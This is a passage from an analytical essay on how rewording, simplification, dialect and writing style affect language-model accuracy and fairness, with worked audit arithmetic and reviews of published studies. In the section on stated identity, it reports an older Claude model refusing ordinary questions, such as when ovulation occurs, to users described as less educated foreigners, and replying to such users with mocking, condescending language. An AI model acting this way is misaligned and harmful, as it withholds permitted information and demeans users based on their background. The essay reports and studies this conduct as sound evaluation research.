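In the 2025 experiment by Anschütz and colleagues, the reviewer found that nine of 216 simplifications (4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%) no longer fitted their label. A model whose average drop is a few points may therefore be behaving correctly. Changed labels can't explain a drop of ten points unless they are concentrated in the output of one simplifier. The paper doesn't say which of the six simplifiers produced them.

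| Source of the nine changed labels | Share changed | 95% interval | Largest drop they could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 216 pairs | 4.2% | 2–8% | About 8 points for any simplifier |
| All in the 36 pairs from one simplifier | 25% | 14–41% | About 41 points for that simplifier, 2 for the others |

Faulty rewrites are plausibly concentrated in certain simplifiers. The reviewer found that the Cochrane simplifier and SimplifyText altered content more than the others, and these two also caused the largest drops on financial news. Because the overall rate of faulty rewrites is low, they are unlikely to fully explain a large drop with a typical simplifier, but that rate is of little use in judging the Cochrane simplifier.

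The interval is also too narrow because the 216 pairs came from only 36 original texts, each simplified by six programs. If a text's label depends on one phrase, several programs may damage that phrase in the same way. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same text, the 216 pairs would carry about as much information as 86 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 8% to about 11%.

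More checking could settle the question. If a reviewer checked 200 unrelated pairs from one simplifier and found eight changed labels, the upper limit on their rate would be just under 8%. Changed labels alone would then not explain a ten-point drop on that simplifier's output.

### Missing details and requests for clarification

A rewrite can leave the correct answer unchanged but remove a detail needed to find it. In that case, the best reply points out what is missing or asks for it. Most benchmarks cannot reward such a reply. A multiple-choice test forces the model to guess, and a strict grader gives a sensible clarifying question no more credit than a wrong answer.

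Agrawal and Carpuat avoided this problem by letting their human readers mark a question as unsupported by the passage. On the output of Keep it Simple, readers marked 64% of the questions this way and chose a wrong answer for only 15%, so they usually noticed that something was missing. A model without this option would have had to guess, and would have looked much worse than these readers even if it had detected the same gaps.

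When a rewrite removes information needed to answer a question, that excuses a wrong or missing answer only if the model declined to answer or had no chance to decline. If the model could have said that the text lacked a date but invented one, it is still responsible for the false claim, even though the rewrite removed the date. A model also fails if it asks for clarification when readers can answer from the same text.

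Evaluators can test this by offering people and models the same option to decline a question, then counting correct answers, wrong answers and declined questions separately. Some declined questions are normal, even on texts written by people.

### Misgraded answers and noise

Rewriting a question may change the style of a correct answer enough for the grader to reject it. Better grading helps, but Hua and colleagues found that even when people graded the answers, correctness on some questions still varied with the instruction. A format error can also matter even if the model understood the question. For example, software that has to read the answer may not be able to use a correct date inside a long sentence.

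Regrading with an LLM judge can introduce new errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether judges give the same verdict when only the wording of their instructions changes, for example from "Answer YES or NO only" to "Answer with one word: YES or NO". It warns that a judge may agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual answers. Judges also change their verdicts when given the identical prompt again.

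An audit depends on individual answers, so the evaluator should use the same instructions for both versions, hide which version an answer belongs to, and have people decide any case where the judge is inconsistent.

Noise may also explain many individual changes, but rarely a large average drop, because its losses and gains mostly cancel out.

A test that uses only questions the model first answered correctly can show a drop in accuracy even if rewording has no effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly each time it is asked. An evaluator keeps the roughly 900 it got right and asks them again without changing a word. The model will now miss about 90 of them. No gains can offset these misses, because the evaluator discarded every question the model first got wrong, so accuracy seems to fall by about ten points.

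Attacks such as the one by Qi and colleagues start only from texts the model classified correctly. This matters little for classifiers that always give the same label to the same text, but it would exaggerate the effect of rewording for a chatbot, whose answers to the same text can vary.

### When the original score was too high

A model may have answered the original correctly because it had memorised the question or matched a familiar phrase. In that case, the score on valid rewrites is a better estimate of its ability, and the drop corrects an inflated original score.

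The drop still counts as a failure under this explanation, because the model answered a valid question wrongly, but the explanation suggests a different remedy. Training on more varied language may help a model that has the skill but loses it in unfamiliar wording. If the model never had the skill, such training may only teach it to recognise more versions of the same questions.

One way to tell whether a drop is a failure of the model is to remove information the model should need and check whether it still gives the original answer. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used this method in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* and also tested whether models detect changes in a question's meaning.

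### Models that ignore real changes

Ismailov and Asanova took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises, and edited the descriptions step by step, up to ten times each. They used three kinds of edit:

- A program deleted 10% of the words at each step but left the starter code in place.
- Claude Sonnet 4 replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical term, for example "characters" with "phonemes".
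- Claude Sonnet 4 replaced one important word so that the task changed, for example "max" with "min".

The researchers also ran each test with the function's descriptive name replaced by the neutral word "solved". They ran three models without extended reasoning (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on every test. They ran three reasoning models only on the tests with technical terms or changed tasks, and only with the name hidden. The six models produced 11,853 results. In the table, a pass means the program passed the original problem's tests.

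| Edit | Passed, name visible | Passed, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure technical terms | 56% | 46% |
| Changed task | 46% | 34% |

When the task has changed, passing the original tests suggests that the model solved the old problem. Ismailov and Asanova count failing those tests as reacting to the change. Only 54% of the programs failed them when the function name was visible.

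The true share of successful adaptations is probably lower. Models failed 8–15% of the problems before any edits. Nobody wrote new tests, so a program that failed the old ones may also have been wrong for the new task. If the edited problems were otherwise as easy as the originals, models kept the old solution for roughly half of the problems they could originally solve.

Some passes may be harmless, however. No one checked Claude's edits, and an edited problem may have the same solution as the original. In one example, a program must count unbroken sequences of non-space characters. Claude changed the task to counting "phonemes", which are units of speech, but all six models still split the text at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova regard this as a failure to adapt, but written text contains no phonemes to count, so the old solution is a reasonable guess at what the user wanted.

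The deletion result is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that models passed 85% of the time after losing 90% of the prompt. But it states that each step deleted 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% of the prompt (0.9¹⁰) after ten steps, not 10%. A descriptive function name may also give away most of the task. The researchers would have preferred models to ask for clarification in some of these cases, but the prompt required code.

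The drop from 85% to 65% when the name was hidden is better evidence of a model failure. Changing one name should not matter if a model reads the description, so the models were relying on the name to identify the problem. This is consistent with memorisation, although a person might also use a good name to fill in a damaged description.

Reasoning did not help. The reasoning models' pass rate on the original tests was 4.0 points higher than the other models' when the prompt contained technical terms, and 1.6 points higher when the task had changed, though the second difference was not significant. Their explanations could also be misleading, since more than half of those that differed clearly from the original explanation still came with code that passed the original tests. A model may therefore repeat a new term in its explanation without using it in the solution.

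These failures are invisible to an invariance test. A model that ignored its input and always answered "neutral" would pass every such test, because its answer would never change. It would also pass on a faulty rewrite that reversed the meaning, such as the one in which the simplifier Access dropped "not" from a sentence about tourism in Spain. Evaluators therefore need a second set of edits that do change the correct answer. They can combine the two results in a simple score:

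D = (share of changed questions with the correct new answer) − (share of valid rewrites with a changed answer)

A model that updates its answer correctly on 80% of the changed questions and changes its answer on 8% of the valid rewrites scores 80 − 8 = 72 points. A perfect model scores 100. A model that always answers "neutral" scores at most the percentage of changed questions whose new answer is "neutral". People have to check both sets, since a faulty "meaning-changing" edit is as misleading as a faulty paraphrase.

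### Auditing the changed answers

An evaluator can separate most of these causes with the following procedure:

1. *Rerun the original.* Run the original and the rewrite about ten times each. If the model succeeds about equally often with both wordings, treat the change as noise.
2. *Audit the rewrites.* Collect all losses and gains, add some questions whose result did not change, and shuffle them. Reviewers compare each rewrite with its original and decide whether the answer is still correct and still obtainable. They do not see the model's answers.
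3. *Test people on both versions.* Give the original to one group and the rewrite to another. Both groups need the knowledge that the question requires.
4. *Regrade the answers.* Graders judge the content without knowing which wording produced it.
5. *Recompute.* Remove invalid rewrites together with their originals, correct the grades, and calculate the drop again.

The reviewers must not see the model's answers, because seeing a wrong answer encourages them to look for a flaw in the rewrite that would excuse it. The unchanged questions also help reduce bias, since reviewers may judge the items differently if they know the model failed on all of them.

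Gains need the same scrutiny as losses. Suppose rewording has no effect and noise produces 30 losses and 30 gains. If an auditor finds reasons to discard ten losses and never checks the gains, the corrected result will show 20 losses and 30 gains, as if rewording had helped. Some gains are also invalid, for instance when a simplifier adds an explanation that contains the answer.

Fresh readers can catch missing details that the reviewers overlooked and also show whether a valid rewrite is harder than the original. An expert can work out that "Ladder of necessities" means Maslow's hierarchy, but may take longer or fail more often than with the standard name. If people lose three points on the same questions and the model loses eight, only the extra five points suggest a weakness specific to the model.

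In the 1,000-question example, the model lost 60 correct answers and gained 20, a net drop of four percentage points. Suppose the audit gives the results below. They assume a less noisy model than before, with noise causing 24 changes instead of 50.

| Finding | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite changed the correct answer | 15 | 0 |
| The rewrite removed a necessary detail | 10 | 0 |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 8 | 0 |
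| The change was noise | 12 | 12 |
| None of these | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 20 |

Faulty rewrites account for 25 of the 60 losses, or 42%, but only 2.5% of all 1,000 rewrites if the rest are valid. As with the style transfers, faulty rewrites can make up a large share of the losses even when they are a small share of all rewrites.

Removing the 25 faulty rewrites leaves 975 questions. The model answered 795 of them correctly in the original wording and 788 in the new wording, counting the eight that the grader had wrongly rejected. Accuracy falls from 81.5% to 80.8%, a drop of 0.7 points instead of four.

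This net loss of seven answers is too small to show that rewording made the model worse on average. Including changes caused by noise, there were 27 losses and 20 gains, so McNemar's test gives (27 − 20)² ÷ 47, or about 1.0, far below the significance threshold of 3.84. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.1 points. Excluding the changes caused by noise raises the test value only to 2.1.

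The 15 unexplained losses are still failures. In each case, the question was valid, people could answer it, and the model was reliably better with one wording than the other. Wording affected correctness on 23 of the 975 questions (2.4%), counting these losses and the eight unexplained gains. The gains count because someone who used the original wording would have received a wrong answer.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many questions the model will answer correctly can treat the two wordings as roughly equal. A hospital would care more about the 15 losses, because a correct answer for one patient does not make up for a wrong answer for another. It should read those 15 questions and check whether they share a feature, such as a negation or a technical term.

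Reviewers may also find failures among the 760 questions that the model seemed to answer correctly both times. Suppose they check 100 of these and find three rewrites that changed the correct answer. The model gave the old answer to all three, so the old key marked it right. At that rate, the 760 questions would include about 23 such failures, more than the 15 that reviewers found among the losses.

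## When is the drop a fairness problem?

A drop in performance is unfair when an identifiable group uses the affected style, gets worse answers than other people, and is harmed as a result. Most paraphrase tests establish none of this. No community writes "Ladder of necessities" for "Hierarchy of needs", so a model that fails on this phrase may be unreliable without being unfair to anyone in particular.

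The harm depends on the stakes and on whether the person can recover from a bad answer. A shopper who gets a useless reply can ask again, but a patient wrongly advised to stay at home may never learn that another wording would have produced better advice.

### Measuring unequal service

The simplest fairness measure is the *gap*, the accuracy for one group minus the accuracy for another. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy for whichever group gets the poorest results. Unlike worst-case accuracy, it compares groups of people, not wordings. In this invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions from two groups of users:

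| Users | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who write in the usual style | 900 | 738 | 82% |
| Those who write in a simple style | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 812 | 81.2% |

The gap is eight points and worst-group accuracy is 74%, but the overall accuracy of 81.2% hides the problem because the second group is small. An evaluator should report both the gap and worst-group accuracy, because a developer could close the gap by making the chatbot worse for the majority, and only worst-group accuracy would show that nobody had gained.

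Small groups also make the measures noisy. With 100 questions from the second group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 17 points. Estimating that group's accuracy to within three points would take about 820 questions. Picking the lowest score among many groups biases the estimate downward. If a model's true accuracy were 80% for each of ten groups, and each group asked 100 questions, the lowest of the ten scores would average about 74%.

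*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, measures robustness and fairness separately, alongside accuracy, calibration, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It puts typing errors and similar slips under robustness, and a change from standard American English to African American English under fairness. In both cases the evaluator rewrites the input and checks whether the score drops. But a dialect, unlike a typing error, belongs to a particular community. A simplified question could therefore test either robustness or fairness, depending on whether the evaluator can identify the people who write that way.

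### From simplified news to its readers

Anschütz and colleagues base a charge of discrimination on simplified news text, but the argument needs several further steps. Professionals write most plain-language text, and the people who read it may write quite differently. Unlike a well-edited plain-language article, their input may have misspellings or missing words, consist of very short requests, or be dictated.

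The inference is more plausible for people who paste plain-language texts into a chatbot. If one person pastes the original article and another pastes the plain version, and only the first gets a correct answer, the second gets worse service. But the published drops are weak evidence, because the largest came from automatic simplifiers that damaged the meaning. Anschütz and colleagues also cite evidence that most readers benefit from simplified language, so many people outside the vulnerable groups use such texts too.

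Tests that reword search queries come closer to what people type, but the names of the rewrites can be misleading. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) notes that people's queries are often less formal and simpler than benchmark questions. Its informal versions use easier words and contractions, but its "readability" versions are deliberately harder to read. In *Out of Style* (2025), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, one score for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions fell by about a third after changes in formality and by 38% after changes in readability. Such a drop is evidence about simple language only if the rewrite made the question easier to read.

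### Health questions in eight styles

Rahman and Lybarger (2025) test this more directly in *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*. They built a benchmark, SPQA, from medical questions posted on Reddit, each with an expert's answer. GPT-4o rewrote 350 questions in eight styles, and ten models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and DeepSeek families answered the originals and all the rewrites. GPT-4o then graded every answer against the expert's answer to the original question.

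The table gives the average drop across the ten models, calculated from the published results and converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last column covers linguistic adaptability, the researchers' term for how well the answer suits the style of the question.

| Style of the question | Correctness | Completeness | Coherence | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score on the originals* | *58.2* | *45.8* | *70.6* | *65.3* |
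| Elementary school | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Middle school | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| High school | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Graduate school | 5.8 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Informal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Formal | 5.2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Layperson | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Medical expert | 7.6 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 10.7 |

These results complicate the claim that models do worse with simple language. Correctness fell more than three times as much for questions in the style of a medical expert as for those in the style of a layperson. All ten models did worse on average with formal and specialised questions than with simple and informal ones. If each style stood for a group of users, experts would be the worst served.

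Scores did fall slightly, by 3.6 points, with elementary-school language. Because the grades have only three levels, this equals about seven answers in 100 dropping by one level. But scores also fell by 2.0 to 2.5 points with GPT-4o's rewrites in the middle-school, high-school, informal and layperson styles. Much of the elementary-school loss may therefore come from the rewriting itself, with little more than one point due to the very simple style.

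Part of the larger loss on formal and expert questions may come from the grading. The experts on Reddit wrote their answers for laypeople, so a good reply to a specialist may contain details that theirs lack. In Rahman and Lybarger's results, coherence also fell more than correctness in every style, although they describe it as relatively stable. A model should be able to write fluently whatever the style of the question, so a ten-point loss of coherence on expert questions suggests that the judge's scores depended on the question as well as the answer.

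The researchers compared the judge's grades on 100 answers with those of three medical students. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.36 with the students' grades, which had an average correlation of 0.47 with one another. The check included only about a dozen answers per style, too few to reveal a consistent bias against a particular style.

### From 364 words to 96

Five graduate students in health informatics checked a separate set of 120 rewrites, 15 in each style. They judged that 104 kept the original meaning, 15 partly kept it and one did not. The paper reports that over 99% preserved the meaning, but that figure counts the partial cases as successes. If each of the 16 rewrites that did not fully keep the meaning lowered the answer's score by one grade, the average score would fall by 6.7 points, more than the average drop in correctness. Lost detail could therefore explain much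 of the result.

The paper's main example shows how this can happen. A person asked for advice about their mother, who lives with severe pain after a car accident two decades ago. The question had 364 words, and the elementary-school version has 96. The shorter version replaces "severed and re-attached" with "hurt her foot and leg", which omits detail a doctor would want to know.

This rewrite is faulty for a robustness test, but for a fairness audit it matters whether people really send such messages. Someone who finds writing difficult may well leave out most of the story, and an evaluator who discards all short messages as invalid would exclude the people the audit is meant to protect. The model may have responded correctly to the message it received, but the person still gets worse advice. SPQA grades a single reply, so it cannot show whether the gap would close if the chatbot could ask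 what happened to the foot.

### Should the answer change with the asker?

The adaptability criterion differs from the usual idea of invariance. Rahman and Lybarger want the medical content to stay the same but the wording to suit the person who asked, so two equally good answers may look quite different. This makes sense for plain language, since a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't read it. *RephQA* (2025) addresses the same problem by measuring the readability of models' answers to the public's health questions.

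However, an answer can match someone's style without helping them. The instructions to SPQA's judge mix the two by covering both how well an answer adopts the question's "style and tone" and whether the asker could read it easily. A person who writes in broken English probably wants clear, correct English back, and imitation can be insulting. Someone who writes briefly may read well and be in a hurry. It would be better to ask people from the group whether they understood the answer and could act on it.

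### Stated identity and writing style

Imitation of this kind appeared in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The experiment put a short biography of the user before each question and left the question itself unchanged. It used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old.

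On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% in every case.

Some of Claude's refusals withheld ordinary knowledge. It would not tell a less educated user which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, although it answered the same question for everyone else. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. One reply about raising a monkey began "I tink da monkey gonna learn". The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models.

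These biographies change several things at once. "Jimmy" from Texas mentions that he "didn't get much schoolin'", writes "ain't" and enjoys fishing. "Alexei" from a Russian village had little schooling and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?". A model could answer worse because of the stated education, the nationality, the grammar or the caricature as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate the results.

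In a further experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows percentage accuracy on the science questions.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
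| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

When the Iranian user's biography stated a lower level of education, Claude's score fell by 25.5 points. The same change lowered Claude's score by 2.4 points for the American user and made no significant difference to GPT-4's scores. The writing hardly changed within each pair, so Claude's drop came mainly from what the biography stated.

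Llama 3's accuracy fell sharply with every biography, and it was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Any extra text seems to have lowered this model's accuracy, so testing it for unequal treatment requires comparing the biographies with each other, rather than only with the no-biography baseline.

The study is good evidence that one older model discriminated against people described to it as uneducated, particularly foreigners. It offers little evidence about people who write in plain words, because the wording of the exam questions never changed. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but the researchers point out that chatbots with a memory can carry personal details from one conversation to the next, so the model may have information about someone's background even if the new question does not reveal it.

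### A missing "is"

Dialect tests change the writing and leave the identity unstated. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. The audit proceeded as follows:

1. The researchers collected questions that Amazon had recommended or that shoppers had asked.
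2. A rule-based program, Multi-VALUE, added grammatical features of five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.
3. The researchers made each version progressively less polished, first removing capital letters, then punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts.
4. They typed every prompt into Amazon's app and marked whether Rufus was wrong or unsure.

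Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard American English, and typing errors made the problem worse. Errors were especially common when a question left out a form of "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English can do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When a question about a particular product contained the verb, Rufus was wrong for 6 of 108 prompts (6%). Without the verb, it was wrong for 25 of 36 (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

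Any English speaker would understand the question, so this is a clear failure of the model. The exact rate is less certain because the 144 prompts apparently come from only six questions, each written in six dialect versions at four levels of polish. The problem may also be specific to Rufus, since a sentence without a verb looks like a list of search terms on a shopping site. If so, it should be fairly easy to fix, and Harvey and colleagues expect that training on a few common grammatical patterns could greatly improve the service.

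The researchers also note limits to their conclusion. A program, Multi-VALUE, generated the dialect text, so the audit shows bias against text in African American or Singaporean English. Showing bias against the speakers themselves would require text they wrote. Multi-VALUE changes mainly grammar, so the prompts lack much of a dialect's vocabulary. It also left many Chicano English prompts unchanged, which makes a difference for that dialect hard to detect. Some speakers may switch to standard English or keywords when they type into an online shop.

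Paired texts that people have already written can also differ in ways other than dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' translations into standard English. The crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. They also removed swear words, against instructions, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words than its translation. Researchers could therefore mistake a model's bad reaction to swearing or informality for a reaction to dialect.

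### Patient messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice by changing patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment. The study used just over 200 messages, some from Reddit and some attached to invented summaries of cancer patients. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or use another clinical resource.

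The researchers also reran the unchanged messages and subtracted the variation between those runs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often advice about managing at home changed after six of their nine edits. The last column covers only cases with clinicians' answers as a reference.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
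| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Some patients received too little care, but overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other answers must have improved. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, but wrong advice to stay at home can let an illness get worse. Two sets of answers can therefore be equally accurate but do different amounts of harm, so a fairness audit should count the two kinds of error separately.

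It is less clear that the edits pushed the models towards recommending less care in general. Averaged over all nine edits, advice about managing at home changed 7.7 points more often than in reruns. Changes to less care made up 3.8 of those points, or about half, as one would expect if the advice shifted at random. The evidence for a real shift is stronger for advice about seeing a clinician, where changes to less care rose by 3.3 points but all changes rose by only 2.4, so changes to more care must have become less common.

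The most direct evidence of unfairness is that the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the researchers added extra spaces. Both groups received the same kind of edit, so a faulty edit probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the two groups may have described different illnesses, and the advice may change more easily for some illnesses than for others.

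In a second experiment, the models diagnosed patients from clinicians' case descriptions, presented whole or as simulated conversations. Accuracy was about seven points lower on average when the cases were edited. The losses were similar for edits as different as swapping the patient's gender, adding spaces and using capital letters, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps in how the researchers processed or graded the edited cases. The paper compares these results with a baseline but does not report how much accuracy would have dropped if the same cases had been rerun without edits.

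Gourabathina and colleagues link their edits to vulnerable groups. Uncertain language, for example, represents patients with health anxiety, while typing errors and extra spaces represent people with limited English or little experience with technology. No one from these groups wrote the messages. Llama 3 8B produced the uncertain and colourful versions, and the researchers suggest using human-written versions as a next step. Real messages from someone with limited English would probably contain unusual grammar and word choices that extra spaces do not reproduce.

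Clinicians may also react to tone. If a frightened message leads both doctors and models to recommend a visit more often, the models' behaviour may still be wrong, but the fault is not unique to them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how people and models respond to the same clinical texts with changes in gender, style or format.

### Formality and plain language in 2026

More recent tests provide little evidence that informal or plain wording is a disadvantage in itself. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 70 questions ranging from very formal to very informal. The most formal questions scored lowest at first, but nine runs had failed for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to phrasing. Four of those failures came from a single question worded at four levels of formality. Without the nine runs, three of the four quality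 scores were at their maximum at every level, and the fourth, completeness, varied without a clear pattern.

The study found no strong evidence of an effect. With only 9 to 15 questions per level, it could easily have missed a small one, and differences can't show up when scores are already at the maximum. Excluding failed runs could also hide a difference. Four of them were refusals by a content filter, and if a filter refuses informal questions more often, people who write informally get worse service.

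*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compares ordinary questions about medical treatments with leading ones, in both technical and plain language. In both styles, the leading questions generally made the models agree less with the medical evidence. Patients who ask leading questions are therefore at risk whether they use plain words or technical terms.

### Testing with people's own words

The most informative evidence would come from messages that people in the affected group wrote for a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 existing texts in ten varieties of English and had native speakers judge the replies. Replies to less privileged varieties contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension. However, the texts were not written for a chatbot, so the results show how models respond to a dialect but not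 how well they help its speakers with a task. Harvey and colleagues regard prompts from real users as the best material for an audit, though expensive to collect. They also mention a public dataset of students' conversations with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot.

Real messages create a new difficulty, because groups may ask about different things and give different amounts of detail. An evaluator can separate the effect of wording by having an editor restate each message in standard English without adding or removing any facts. Suppose a chatbot helps 70% of people with reading difficulties when they use their own words, 74% when it receives the restated messages, and 82% of other users:

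total gap = 82 − 70 = 12 points

due to wording = 74 − 70 = 4 points

due to everything else = 82 − 74 = 8 points

Training the model on more varied language might recover the four points. The other eight could come from missing details or harder questions, and a chatbot that asked for the missing details might recover some of those points. A test that only simplified existing benchmark questions could detect at most the four points, and only if the simplified text resembled what these people write.
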